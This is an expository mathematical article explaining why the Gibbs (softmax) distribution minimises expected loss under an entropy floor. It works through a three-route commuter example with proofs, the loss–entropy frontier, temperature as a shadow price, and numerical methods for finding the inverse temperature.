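# Minimising expected loss under an entropy constraint

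## The choice problem and its terms

Minimising expected loss under an entropy constraint is an optimisation problem in which an agent picks at random among several options whose losses it knows. The agent sets the probability of each option to make its average loss as low as possible, but the probabilities must have at least a stated amount of entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. The solution is the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, in which an option's probability falls exponentially as its loss rises. Economists call the same formula the logit rule, and computer scientists call it softmax.

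The problem goes by many names because each field averages a different quantity. Belavkin's *On One Variational Problem of Information Theory* lists utility or profit in economics, payoff in game theory, reward in cybernetics and energy in physics. Belavkin also notes that the solution appears in simulated annealing (a randomised optimisation method), Boltzmann machines (an early kind of neural network) and psychologists' models of human choice.

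### Losses and distributions

Suppose there are n options. Option i has a loss ℓᵢ, a number for which lower is better. Economists usually work with utility, which is minus loss, so minimising expected loss and maximising expected utility are one task. A distribution p gives each option a probability pᵢ. No probability is negative, and together they add to one. The expected loss is the sum of each probability times its loss, and the problem reads:

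minimise Σ pᵢℓᵢ over all distributions p, subject to H(p) ≥ h

Here H(p) is the entropy of p and h is a fixed number.

For example, a commuter has three routes to work. The quickest has a loss of 0, and the other two, which take one and two minutes longer, have losses of 1 and 2. Using the three routes equally often gives an expected loss of (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. With no condition on entropy, the commuter would take the quickest route every day, for an expected loss of 0. Adding five minutes to every route would raise the expected loss of every distribution by five but wouldn't change which distribution is best, because only differences between losses matter.

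### Entropy, in nats and bits

The entropy of a distribution is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where an option with zero probability contributes nothing. The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, a word that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credits to J. W. Tukey. One bit is 0.693 nats, the entropy of a fair coin. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.325 nats, or 0.47 bits.

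Entropy is zero exactly when one option has all the probability. It is greatest, at ln n, when all n options are equally likely. For three routes the maximum is ln 3, about 1.099 nats or 1.585 bits, so a commuter can meet a requirement of one bit but not two. Moving probability between two options raises the entropy whenever it brings their probabilities closer together.

Many other formulas also rise as probabilities become more equal, but Shannon showed that this one is the only one, up to the choice of unit, that meets three requirements. It must change continuously with the probabilities. It must grow with the number of options when they are equally likely. When a choice is made in stages, the entropies of the stages, each weighted by the probability of reaching it, must add up to the entropy of the whole choice. For example, one can draw directly from three options with probabilities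 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, or toss a fair coin, take the first option on heads, and on tails choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The coin contributes 0.693 nats. The second choice has an entropy of 0.637 nats but occurs only half the time, so it contributes 0.318. The total is 1.011 nats, the same as for the direct draw.

Shannon put little weight on this derivation and justified entropy by its consequences, one of which applies directly to repeated choice. If an agent chooses N times, independently and with entropy H in nats, then for large N the record of its choices almost certainly belongs to a set of about e^(NH) sequences of roughly similar probability. At one bit per day, a hundred days of commuting give about 2¹⁰⁰ typical records, out of 3¹⁰⁰ possible. This is a good reason to use entropy when the variety of a long record matters, but a weaker one when the agent chooses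 once. A different measure of spread would lead to a different rule of choice. In *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization*, Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues (2018) use entropy to compare the riskiness of distributions, but acknowledge that they need extra conditions to single it out, including that the measure be a sum with one term for each option.

### Relative entropy

Relative entropy compares a distribution p with a reference distribution q, the default from which p departs:

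KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Let q be the uniform distribution over the three routes, and let p be a fair coin between the two quickest. Each of the two has gone from a probability of 1/3 to 1/2, so KL(p‖q) = ln 1.5 = 0.405 nats. The order matters. KL(q‖p) is infinite here, because the uniform distribution sometimes picks the slowest route and the coin never does. (Shannon used the phrase "relative entropy" for something else, the ratio of an entropy to its maximum. Modern usage has dropped that meaning.)

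When the reference is uniform, every qᵢ is 1/n and the formula simplifies:

KL(p‖uniform) = Σ pᵢ ln(n pᵢ) = ln n − H(p)

The formula holds for the coin, where 1.099 − 0.693 is again 0.405. Requiring entropy to be at least h is therefore the same as requiring relative entropy from the uniform distribution to be at most ln n − h. If an agent starts indifferent among the options and has to process information to favour some over others, a minimum entropy limits how much information it can process. With three options and a minimum of one bit, the limit is 0.585 bits.

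An agent may also start from habits or beliefs that are far from uniform. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making*, treat that general case by penalising the use of information, measured as relative entropy from the agent's prior beliefs. This reduces to the plain entropy condition when those beliefs are uniform. Their agent always takes the best option when there is no penalty and falls back on its prior when the penalty is too high.

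### Floor, equality and ceiling

The phrase "entropy budget" can mean a floor (entropy of at least h), an equality (exactly h) or a ceiling (at most h).

Requiring entropy of at least h (the floor) gives the same lowest expected loss as requiring entropy of exactly h (the equality). If a distribution has more entropy than the floor requires and its expected loss is higher than the best option's loss, the agent can lower the loss by moving a little probability from every other option to the best one. A small enough move keeps the entropy above the floor. The best distribution therefore has an entropy of exactly h, unless options tie for best, in which case it can have more. If two routes are tied for quickest, choosing between them with a fair coin gives one bit of entropy without raising the expected loss, so a floor of up to one bit has no effect on the lowest loss.

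A ceiling on entropy doesn't raise the minimum expected loss of an agent acting alone. The agent can put all its probability on the best option, which minimises expected loss and has zero entropy, so it satisfies any ceiling. In single-agent choice, only a floor can raise the minimum. A ceiling, which would suit an agent with a limited supply of randomness such as coin flips, matters in games, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

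The two conditions also differ in their geometry. A mixture of two distributions never has less entropy than the lower of the pair, so the distributions above an entropy floor form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the region. The distributions below a ceiling do not, because mixing can raise entropy past the ceiling. For example, "always the first route" and "always the second route" both have zero entropy, but their even mixture has one bit. Allahverdyan and colleagues find the same asymmetry when they hold expected cost fixed. Maximising entropy then has a single solution, while minimising it has several local minima, and a small change in the expected cost can make the agent's probabilities jump from one minimum to another.

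### Origins

The mathematics of the choice problem goes back at least to Gibbs (1902), who studied ensembles in *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics*. An ensemble is an imaginary collection of many copies of one physical system in different states. Gibbs called a distribution "canonical" if the logarithm of a state's probability is a linear function of its energy, and proved that such a distribution has more entropy than any other with the same average energy. He added that the theorem still holds if some other function of the state replaces energy, so it can be applied to loss. The choice problem instead fixes the entropy and looks for the lowest average loss. Evans and Prokopenko describe the two problems as dual.

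Shannon arrived at the formula for entropy by studying telegraphs and telephones, and noted that physicists already had it. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes connected the two lines of work by reading Gibbs's result as a rule of inference. Jaynes argued that someone who knows only an average should adopt the distribution with the greatest entropy consistent with that average, since choosing any other would mean assuming more than they know.

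The Soviet physicist Ruslan Stratonovich brought decisions into information theory with a 1965 paper on the value of information. Belavkin, Pardalos and colleagues (2020), who edited the English edition of his later book, describe that value in *Definition of the value of information* as the greatest benefit that a given amount of information can bring to someone trying to reduce an average cost. The book, *Theory of Information and its Value* (Stratonovich, 2020), builds on lectures from 1963 to 1965. An abridged Russian edition appeared in 1975, and the English edition more than twenty years after Stratonovich's death. In its foreword, Roman Belavkin recalls working on models of human learning in the late 1990s and wondering why so many learning algorithms made decisions using a formula from thermodynamics. He found the answer in an old copy of Stratonovich's book on a parent's shelf. A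 short note by Belavkin states the problem in the form used here, as maximising an expected value, or equivalently minimising a cost, over all distributions whose entropy is no lower than a given number.

### Why an agent might face a floor

An agent that knows which option is best could simply take it, so the floor needs a reason.

Imprecise control is one possible reason for an entropy floor, though it fits the problem only loosely. A person with an unsteady hand will sometimes press the wrong button, whatever they intend. The tremor produces its own pattern of errors, which typically land on the neighbouring button. An entropy floor fixes only the total amount of spread, so the agent can steer its unavoidable errors towards the options where they do least harm.

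Economists and cognitive scientists most often justify the entropy constraint by limited computation. Evans and Prokopenko write the problem with an explicit minimum entropy and interpret it as a limit on the agent's ability to process information, for instance when it is impractical to consider every outcome. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), a decision-maker with bounded resources cannot pick the best lottery every time, so its choices become random, and it weighs gains in utility against a penalty for moving from its initial probabilities to its final ones. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) likewise treats deliberation as turning prior choice probabilities into posterior ones under an information constraint. Models of limited attention apply a similar idea to what an agent observes before it acts. All of these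 accounts assume that relative entropy is the right measure of the effort of thinking. This assumption is convenient and gives an exact solution, but the choice problem itself provides no evidence for it.

An agent may also want variety. Allahverdyan and colleagues give the example of a hundred eggs and several baskets, where the sturdiest basket looks strong enough to hold them all. Putting every egg in it is still unwise, because the weight may weaken the basket, an accident may damage it, and the owner never learns whether another basket was stronger. They note that without a reason to explore, the agent would take the action with the lowest expected loss every time. But a wish to explore does not by itself lead to an entropy floor. The agent in their model decides how much extra expected loss to accept for exploration, then chooses the distribution with the least entropy at the resulting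 expected loss, which they regard as the cautious way to explore.

### One bit among three options

The commuter now faces the full problem, with losses of 0, 1 and 2 and a required entropy of at least one bit. An obvious option is to flip a fair coin between the two quickest routes, which gives exactly one bit of entropy and an expected loss of 0.5. The table compares this with some alternatives.

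| Probabilities of the routes with losses 0, 1 and 2 | Entropy (nats) | Entropy (bits) | Expected loss | At least one bit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.394 | 0.57 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.731 | 1.05 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 1.58 | 1.00 | Yes |

A commuter can do better than the coin by taking the quickest route three days in four and dividing the remaining days between the other two. This choice has an entropy of 0.731 nats, more than the coin's, and an expected loss of only 0.35. Taking the slowest route occasionally helps because small probabilities add a lot of entropy for their size. A probability of 0.01 contributes 0.046 nats and, on the slowest route, adds only 0.02 to the expected loss. The added entropy lets the commuter take the quickest route far more often than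 every other day. Since 0.731 nats is still above the floor of 0.693, the commuter can move a little more probability to the quickest route and bring the loss below 0.35.

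## Why the best distribution is a Gibbs distribution

For any entropy floor between two limits, the distribution with the lowest expected loss has the form

pᵢ = exp(−βℓᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(−βℓᵢ)

This is the Gibbs distribution. The inverse temperature β is a positive number that depends on the entropy floor, and the partition function Z makes the probabilities add to one. The upper limit on the floor is ln n, and the lower limit is zero unless several options tie for best.

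Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels Z:

pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(−β(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ))

Equal differences in loss therefore produce equal ratios of probability. For the commuter with a floor of one bit, each extra minute divides a route's probability by about 3.8.

### The Lagrangian

The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number, and then looks for a point where all the derivatives are zero. The choice problem has two constraints, the entropy floor and the requirement that the probabilities add to one. With multipliers T and μ, the Lagrangian is

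L = Σ pᵢℓᵢ + T(h − H(p)) + μ(Σ pᵢ − 1)

T cannot be negative, because falling short of the floor has to count against a distribution. μ can have either sign. Since the derivative of pᵢ ln pᵢ is ln pᵢ + 1, setting the derivative of L with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

ℓᵢ + T(ln pᵢ + 1) + μ = 0

or, when T is positive,

ln pᵢ = −ℓᵢ/T − (1 + μ/T)

The term in brackets is the same for every option, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/T). Making the probabilities add to one fixes μ and gives the Gibbs formula with β = 1/T. Making the entropy equal h then fixes T, which is the temperature and also the rate at which the minimum expected loss rises as h increases. Belavkin derives the same formula slightly differently, first solving for positive numbers with any total and then normalising them.

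The first-order condition also describes small trades between options. When the commuter moves a little probability from a slower route to a quicker one, the expected loss falls in proportion to the difference in minutes, and entropy falls in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, from the quickest route to the slowest, moving probability from the middle route to the quickest saves one minute for every ln(0.75/0.15) = 1.61 nats given up, or 0.62 minutes per nat. Moving it from the slowest route to the quickest saves two minutes for every 2.01 nats, or 0.99 minutes per nat.

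Because these rates differ, the commuter can reduce the expected loss without reducing the entropy. Taking probability from the slowest route lowers both, and moving some from the quickest route to the middle one then restores the entropy while adding back less loss than the first move removed. Such improvements are possible until every pair of routes has the same rate. The logarithm of the ratio between any two routes' probabilities is then proportional to the difference in their losses, as in the Gibbs formula.

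### Why the first-order conditions suffice

An entropy floor makes the problem convex, so a point where the derivatives vanish is the true minimum, whereas in many problems it is only a local minimum, or even a maximum. The expected loss is linear in the probabilities, and any mixture of two distributions that meet the floor also meets it. From any permitted distribution that is not the true minimum, the agent can therefore move in a straight line towards one with a lower loss, reducing the loss all the way without going below the floor.

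The Lagrangian makes this argument more formal. For T ≥ 0 it is a convex function of p, so a point p* where its derivatives are zero minimises it. Suppose p* also has entropy exactly h. Any other distribution p that meets the entropy floor has h − H(p) ≤ 0, so its expected loss is at least L(p), which is at least L(p*). Since L(p*) equals the expected loss of p*, no permitted distribution can do better than p*.

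The converse, that a solution must satisfy the first-order conditions, relies on Slater's condition, which holds if at least one distribution has entropy strictly above the floor. The uniform distribution does whenever h is below ln n. Van Assel, Vayer and colleagues (2023) follow these steps in *SNEkhorn* for a data visualisation problem. The options are the neighbours of a data point, the losses are the distances to them, and the floor prevents all the weight from going to the nearest neighbour.

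Options with zero probability need separate treatment. Martin, in *The maximum entropy state*, criticises the standard use of multipliers in the reverse problem of maximising entropy at a given average. The derivatives of entropy do not exist where a probability is zero, so the method cannot detect a solution there. Such a solution occurs, for example, when the required average equals the smallest possible value and only one option has that value, because all the probability must then go on that option.

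Under an entropy floor, the best distribution normally gives every option a positive probability, because entropy rises steeply as a probability increases from zero. The derivative of H with respect to pᵢ is −ln pᵢ − 1, which grows without limit as pᵢ approaches zero. Moving a small probability ε to an unused option raises the entropy by roughly ε ln(1/ε) but raises the expected loss by at most ε times the range of the losses. When ε is small enough, the extra entropy allows a change elsewhere in the distribution that lowers the expected loss by more than this increase.

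For example, suppose the commuter starts by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two quickest routes, then moves 0.01 of probability from the middle route to the slowest. The entropy rises from 0.693 nats (one bit) to 0.742 nats, and the expected loss rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The commuter can now raise the probability of the quickest route to about 0.65 and still have one bit of entropy, which reduces the expected loss to about 0.36. This argument fails only when the best options already have all the probability, because then the expected loss can't be reduced any further.

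### A proof without calculus

A short proof avoids derivatives altogether. It needs only the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Let p be any distribution, and let q be a distribution in which every option has positive probability. Apply the fact to x = qᵢ/pᵢ, multiply by pᵢ, and add up over the options that p uses:

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0

The last sum cannot be positive, because the pᵢ add to one and the qᵢ for the same options add to at most one. Rearranging gives Gibbs' inequality:

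H(p) ≤ −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

The two sides are equal only when p and q are the same distribution.

Now let q be the Gibbs distribution g with inverse temperature β. By its formula, −ln gᵢ = βℓᵢ + ln Z. Writing E(p) for the expected loss of p, the inequality becomes

H(p) ≤ βE(p) + ln Z

This holds for every distribution p, with equality when p is g. Suppose that β is positive and that g has an entropy of exactly h. Then, for any p that meets the floor,

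βE(g) + ln Z = h ≤ H(p) ≤ βE(p) + ln Z

Subtracting ln Z and dividing by β leaves E(g) ≤ E(p). If the two losses are equal, every step in the chain is an equality, so p must equal g and the Gibbs distribution is the only solution. The proof allows p to have zero probabilities, so it also answers Martin's objection.

Martin uses the same logarithm fact to prove in full that a Gibbs distribution minimises expected loss minus entropy, which is the fixed-temperature problem with T = 1. Martin then uses this result to solve the problem with a given average. The proof needs Z to be finite, which may not hold when there are infinitely many options.

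The gap between the two sides of the inequality measures how much a distribution wastes. Sparaciari, Oppenheim and Fritz (2016), in *A Resource Theory for Work and Heat*, show in a physical setting that it equals the relative entropy from the Gibbs distribution:

βE(p) + ln Z − H(p) = KL(p‖g)

Since βE(g) + ln Z = h, the excess loss of any distribution over the best one is

E(p) − E(g) = [KL(p‖g) + H(p) − h]/β

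An agent's expected loss can thus exceed the minimum because its distribution differs from the Gibbs distribution, which the relative entropy measures, or because its distribution has more entropy than the floor requires.

### The commuter's distribution

To solve the commuter's problem, one needs the value of β at which the Gibbs distribution has one bit of entropy. Exactly one positive value works, because entropy falls steadily as β rises. The reason lies in two properties of the partition function. The derivative of ln Z with respect to β is minus the expected loss, and the derivative of the expected loss is minus the variance of the loss. Since the Gibbs distribution has entropy H = βE + ln Z, it follows that

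dH/dβ = −β × (variance of the loss)

This is negative for every positive β unless all the losses are equal.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) state equivalent properties for classifiers, which are programs that assign probabilities to possible labels. Engineers often multiply a classifier's scores by β to make its predictions more or less confident, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that lowering β always raises the entropy of those predictions. The distribution becomes uniform as β approaches zero, and all the probability moves to the best option as β grows without limit.

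With losses of 0, 1 and 2, the three Gibbs probabilities are in the ratio 1 : e^(−β) : e^(−2β). No simple formula gives β for a chosen entropy, but trial and error finds it quickly. β is too low if the entropy is above the floor and too high if it is below.

| β | Probabilities of the routes with losses 0, 1 and 2 | Entropy (nats) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.000 |
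| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.832 | 0.425 |
| 1.326 | 0.749, 0.199, 0.053 | 0.693 | 0.304 |
| 1.5 | 0.786, 0.175, 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.441 | 0.149 |

The answer is β ≈ 1.326. Over 250 working days, the commuter takes the quickest route about 187 times, the middle one 50 times and the slowest 13 times, and loses about 76 minutes. Flipping a fair coin to choose between the two quickest routes would give the same entropy, but the commuter would lose 125 minutes.

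The excess-loss formula explains the difference. The coin has a relative entropy of 0.260 nats from the Gibbs distribution and no surplus entropy, so its excess loss is 0.260/1.326 = 0.196 minutes a day. The distribution 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 has an excess loss of only 0.046 minutes a day, of which 0.018 comes from its relative entropy and 0.028 from its surplus entropy. It uses the quickest route almost exactly as often as the best distribution does, but the slowest route nearly twice as often.

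### When the entropy must be exactly h

Physicists often hold entropy fixed instead of setting a minimum. Bera, Riera and colleagues (2017), in *Thermodynamics as a Consequence of Information Conservation*, look for the lowest-energy state that a physical system can reach through operations that leave its entropy unchanged. This state is again the Gibbs distribution. Its energy is the part of the system's original energy that no such operation can extract as work.

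Requiring the entropy to equal a given value leads to the same minimum as requiring it to be at least that value, but the equality version is harder to handle because its permitted distributions do not form a convex set. For example, with three routes and a required entropy of exactly one bit, a fair coin between the two quickest routes is permitted, and so is a fair coin between the two slowest. An even mixture of the two gives the routes probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which is not permitted because its entropy is 1.5 bits.

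The first-order conditions no longer identify the best distribution, since the multiplier of an equality constraint can be negative. In the commuter's problem at one bit of entropy, they have a second solution at β = −1.326, with the probabilities reversed to 0.053, 0.199 and 0.749. Its expected loss is 1.696, the largest possible at that entropy. In the short proof, Gibbs' inequality still holds when β is negative, but dividing by β reverses the final comparison, so E(g) ≥ E(p) for every p with the same entropy. Sparaciari and colleagues obtain the negative case by changing the sign of the energy, which turns the best states into the worst.

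Physical systems can have a negative β. *Bounds on the capacity and power of quantum batteries* (2018) describes this condition as population inversion, in which higher-energy states are more likely than lower-energy ones. Sparaciari and colleagues note that lasers rely on it. A negative β is not useful to an agent that wants a low loss, because it makes higher-loss states more likely.

Fixing the entropy can also cause a search that takes small steps to stop at a poor solution. Suppose the commuter must keep the entropy at exactly 0.325 nats and starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0. Giving the slowest route a little probability would raise the entropy, so the commuter would have to offset this by concentrating further on the middle route. Both changes increase the loss. The starting point is therefore a local minimum, with an expected loss of 0.9, although the best distribution at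 that entropy has a loss of about 0.096. With a floor, the commuter could move probability from the middle route to the quickest, because the entropy could rise along the way.

Mattei and Loureiro find another use for the equality version. They show that, among all distributions with a required entropy, rescaling a classifier's scores gives the one closest to the original in relative entropy. If the original is a Gibbs distribution with inverse temperature β₀ and partition function Z₀, the relative entropy of p from it is β₀E(p) + ln Z₀ − H(p). Once H(p) is fixed, only E(p) can vary, so for positive β₀ the closest distribution is the one with the lowest expected loss.

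### Ties and impossible floors

No distribution can meet an entropy floor above ln n, such as two bits for three routes. With a fourth route, the commuter could reach two bits only by using all four equally often, however slow the new one was.

An entropy floor of ln n leaves only the uniform distribution, which is the Gibbs distribution with β = 0. The Lagrangian method fails here unless all the losses are equal, because the uniform distribution gives every option the same ln pᵢ and no finite T can balance unequal losses in the first-order condition. Slater's condition also fails, since no distribution has entropy above the floor. This floor is equivalent to a limit of zero on relative entropy from the uniform distribution. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), which uses a limit on relative entropy in training language models, treats zero as a separate case because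 it permits only the reference distribution. Any positive limit satisfies Slater's condition.

If m options tie for the lowest loss, an agent can reach any entropy up to ln m by choosing only among them. An entropy floor at or below ln m therefore does not raise the minimum expected loss, and the multiplier T is zero.

Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reach the same threshold by maximising expected cost over all distributions within a relative entropy of η from a reference distribution. Their multiplier is zero exactly when ln κ + η ≥ 0, where κ is the reference probability of the highest-cost outcomes. If cost is minus loss and the reference is uniform, then κ = m/n and η = ln n − h, so the condition becomes h ≤ ln m.

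Below this threshold the solution is usually not unique. With losses of 0, 0 and 1 and a floor of 0.325 nats, the commuter can take the first route with any probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and the second route the rest of the time. At a floor of exactly one bit, the only solution is to take each of these two routes with probability 1/2. This isn't a Gibbs distribution for any finite β, because it never uses the third route, but Gibbs distributions approach it as β grows. Above one bit, the solution is again a Gibbs distribution with finite β. A floor of 0.8 nats gives β ≈ 2.87, and the commuter takes the third route about one day in 36.

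Physicists call this case, in which several states share the lowest energy, a degenerate ground state. Bera and colleagues therefore limit their result to entropies strictly above the ground state's. Van Assel and colleagues require only that the losses are not all equal, which is too weak. They argue that a multiplier of zero would force all the losses to be equal, but this follows only if every option has positive probability. With losses of 0, 0 and 1 and an entropy floor of one bit, the multiplier is zero, the losses differ, and the best distribution gives the third option zero probability.

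## Temperature as the price of entropy

The loss–entropy frontier L*(h) is the lowest expected loss that any distribution with an entropy of at least h can have. For the commuter, it is 0 at h = 0, 0.304 at one bit, and 1 at h = ln 3, where only the uniform distribution meets the constraint. The slope of this curve is the temperature T, the rate at which the lowest expected loss rises as the required entropy increases.

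### The shape of the frontier

Raising the entropy floor h only removes distributions from the feasible set, so the minimum expected loss L* never falls as h rises. If m options tie for the lowest loss, L* stays constant until h reaches ln m and then rises.

The frontier is also convex. An even mixture of the best distributions for two entropy floors has the average of their expected losses, and its entropy is at least the average of the two floors. The lowest loss at the halfway floor therefore can't exceed the average loss. For example, the commuter could take the quickest route every day (loss 0, entropy 0) or use all three equally often (loss 1, entropy 1.099 nats). An even mixture of the two has a loss of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.868 nats, which is above the halfway floor of 0.549.

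A similar curve appears in research on the value of information. *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case* (2024) describes the highest attainable expected utility as a concave function of the amount of information, with temperature as the multiplier on the information limit. Each extra nat of information adds less expected utility than the one before, just as each extra nat of required entropy raises the minimum expected loss by more.

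### The slope

At the solution, the constraint terms T(h − H(p)) and μ(Σ pᵢ − 1) are zero, so L*(h) equals the Lagrangian. A small rise in h changes the best p, T and μ as well. The change in p has no first-order effect, because the derivatives with respect to p are zero at the solution. Changes in T and μ have none either, because the expressions they multiply are zero. Only the direct effect of h remains, and its coefficient is T:

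dL*/dh = T

This is the envelope argument, which Belavkin gives for a general constraint before applying it to entropy. Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price.

For the commuter with an entropy floor of one bit, T = 1/1.326, or about 0.754 minutes per nat and 0.52 minutes per bit. Raising the floor by 0.01 nats would increase the expected loss by about 0.0075 minutes a day, or roughly two minutes over 250 working days.

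The temperature gives the increase in expected loss per nat only for small changes in entropy. Raising the entropy floor from one bit to the entropy of the uniform distribution adds just 0.405 nats and increases the expected loss by 0.696 minutes, an average of 1.72 minutes per nat. The table gives the temperature at several entropy floors.

| Entropy floor (bits) | β | Lowest expected loss | Price per nat | Price per bit |
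|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.23 | 0.041 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 2.33 | 0.105 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.304 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.460 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| 1.50 | 0.43 | 0.722 | 2.33 | 1.61 |
| 1.58 | 0.10 | 0.932 | 9.83 | 6.81 |

Because the frontier is convex, it lies on or above its tangent at every point, a general property that *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* uses to prove that multipliers exist. One solution therefore limits what is possible at every other floor:

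L*(h′) ≥ L*(h) + T(h′ − h)

From the one-bit solution alone, the commuter can calculate that an entropy floor of 1.5 bits adds at least 0.304 + 0.754 × 0.347 = 0.566 minutes to the expected loss. The actual increase is 0.722 minutes.

The inverse temperature, 1.326 nats per minute, is the same rate expressed as entropy per minute of loss. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes it as an exchange rate between information and utility. Physicists define temperature by the same slope. In *Probabilistic Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2015), 1/T is the derivative of entropy with respect to average energy.

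T also measures the value of information. With a uniform reference distribution, lowering the entropy floor by one nat lets the agent process one more nat. *The geometry of moral decision making* (Friedrich, 2025) allows any reference distribution that gives every option some probability. If the agent takes the best option with probability q by default, information beyond −ln q nats has no value, because −ln q nats are enough to take the best option every time. A commuter who takes the quickest route on 80% of days by default needs only 0.223 nats to take it every day.

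### How loss and entropy respond to β

The derivatives with respect to β give the slope again and also provide a way to find β. The derivative of ln Z is −E, where E is the expected loss under the Gibbs distribution, so differentiating the Gibbs formula gives

dpᵢ/dβ = pᵢ(E − ℓᵢ)

As β rises, options with a below-average loss gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by ℓᵢ and adding up over the options gives

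dE/dβ = E² − Σ pᵢℓᵢ² = −Var(loss)

with the variance also taken under the Gibbs distribution. This is the step behind the entropy formula used to find the commuter's distribution, dH/dβ = −β Var(loss).

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), which concerns attention in neural networks, gives the full proof. Therefore, if one option is strictly best, each entropy floor between 0 and ln n determines exactly one β.

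*A Predictive Theory of Games* reaches a slightly weaker conclusion by a different argument. A Gibbs distribution has the greatest entropy of all distributions whose expected loss is no higher than its own. Raising β lowers that expected loss, so fewer distributions meet the condition, and the greatest entropy among them cannot rise.

Dividing the two derivatives cancels the variance and confirms the price:

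dL*/dh = (−Var)/(−β Var) = 1/β = T

Friedrich obtains the same slope for a limit on mutual information, the amount an agent's action reveals about what it has observed. Differentiating once more shows how quickly the price rises:

d²L*/dh² = T³/Var(loss)

At one bit the variance is 0.317, so the price is rising at about 1.35 minutes per nat for each additional nat.

### The two ends of the frontier

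When one option is strictly best, the price tends to zero as the floor does, but very slowly. If the second-best option is worse by Δ, a small floor h requires a β of roughly ln(1/h)/Δ, so the price is roughly Δ/ln(1/h). Even at a floor of 0.001 nats, the commuter's price is about 0.11 minutes per nat, a seventh of the price at a floor of one bit. If m options tie for best, the price rises smoothly from zero once the floor passes ln m.

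Near the uniform distribution the price grows without limit. When β is small, the variance is close to σ², the variance of the losses when all the options are equally likely. Adding up the derivative from zero gives ln n − H ≈ β²σ²/2, so

T ≈ σ/√(2(ln n − h))

The expected loss stays finite because it can't exceed the plain average of the losses. Because the temperature is high when the entropy floor is very strict, relaxing the floor slightly reduces the expected loss a lot. If the commuter must use all three routes equally often, lowering the floor by 0.01 nats, less than 1% of the entropy, cuts the expected loss from 1 to about 0.885.

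Gibbs distributions with negative β trace a second curve above the frontier, which gives the highest expected loss at each entropy. The two curves meet at the uniform distribution in a rounded tip with a vertical tangent, which is why the frontier's slope is infinite there. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) plots a similar pair of branches for expected utility under an information limit, one for gains and one for losses.

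### Finding β for a given entropy

Since entropy falls steadily with β, a simple search finds the value that meets the floor:

1. Check that h is above ln m, where m is the number of options tied for best, and below ln n.
2. Find one β at which the entropy is above h and a larger one at which it is below. These two values bracket the answer.
3. Take a Newton step, which replaces β with β + (H(β) − h)/(β Var). If the result is outside the bracket, use the midpoint of the bracket instead.
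4. Compute the entropy at the new β, use it to narrow the bracket, and repeat from step 3 until H is close enough to h.

The derivative formula gives the lower end of the bracket. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest losses, the variance is at most R²/4, so raising β from zero lowers entropy by at most β²R²/8. To lower entropy from ln n to the floor h, β must therefore be at least √(8(ln n − h))/R, which is 0.90 for the commuter. Doubling this value until the entropy is below the floor gives the upper end, here 1.80. Bisection alone would need about 20 steps to find β to within a millionth.

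Newton's method is much faster. At β = 1 the commuter's entropy is 0.832 nats and the variance is 0.424, so the step lands at

1 + (0.832 − 0.693)/0.424 ≈ 1.328

A second step gives 1.3262, correct to four decimal places. The method converges quickly here because the slope of the entropy barely changes over this range, from −0.424 at β = 1 to −0.420 at β = 1.328.

Without the bracket, Newton's method can fail from a poor starting point. At β = 0 the slope is zero, so the step is undefined. From β = 0.1, where the entropy curve is still nearly flat, the first step overshoots to 6.16 and the next lands near −46.

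*Entropic Affinities* (Vladymyrov and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2013) combines derivative-based steps with bisection in this way to set the weights of neighbouring data points. Every point needs its own β, so each search starts from the solution for a similar point and takes just over one step on average. In one test, bisection alone took more than ten minutes and the combined method took one minute.

In the supplementary material to that paper, Carreira-Perpiñán and Vladymyrov (2013) search over ln β, which rules out negative values of β. This isn't always quicker. For the commuter, the first step from β = 1 would land at 1.388. They also derive limits for β that need no search, which are 0.32 and 2.42 for the commuter. The software library TorchDR has a function that computes these limits.

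### Near-ties and very large losses

When two options are almost equally good, a small change in the entropy floor can change β greatly. If the losses are 0, 0.001 and 1, a floor of one bit (about 0.693 nats) gives β ≈ 12.7, a floor of 0.69 nats gives about 159, and a floor of 0.325 nats gives about 2,197. For β between about 13 and 50, the agent chooses between the two best options with nearly equal probability, and the entropy stays close to ln 2. So a Newton step from β = 13 towards the floor of 0.325 nats overshoots to about 20,500.

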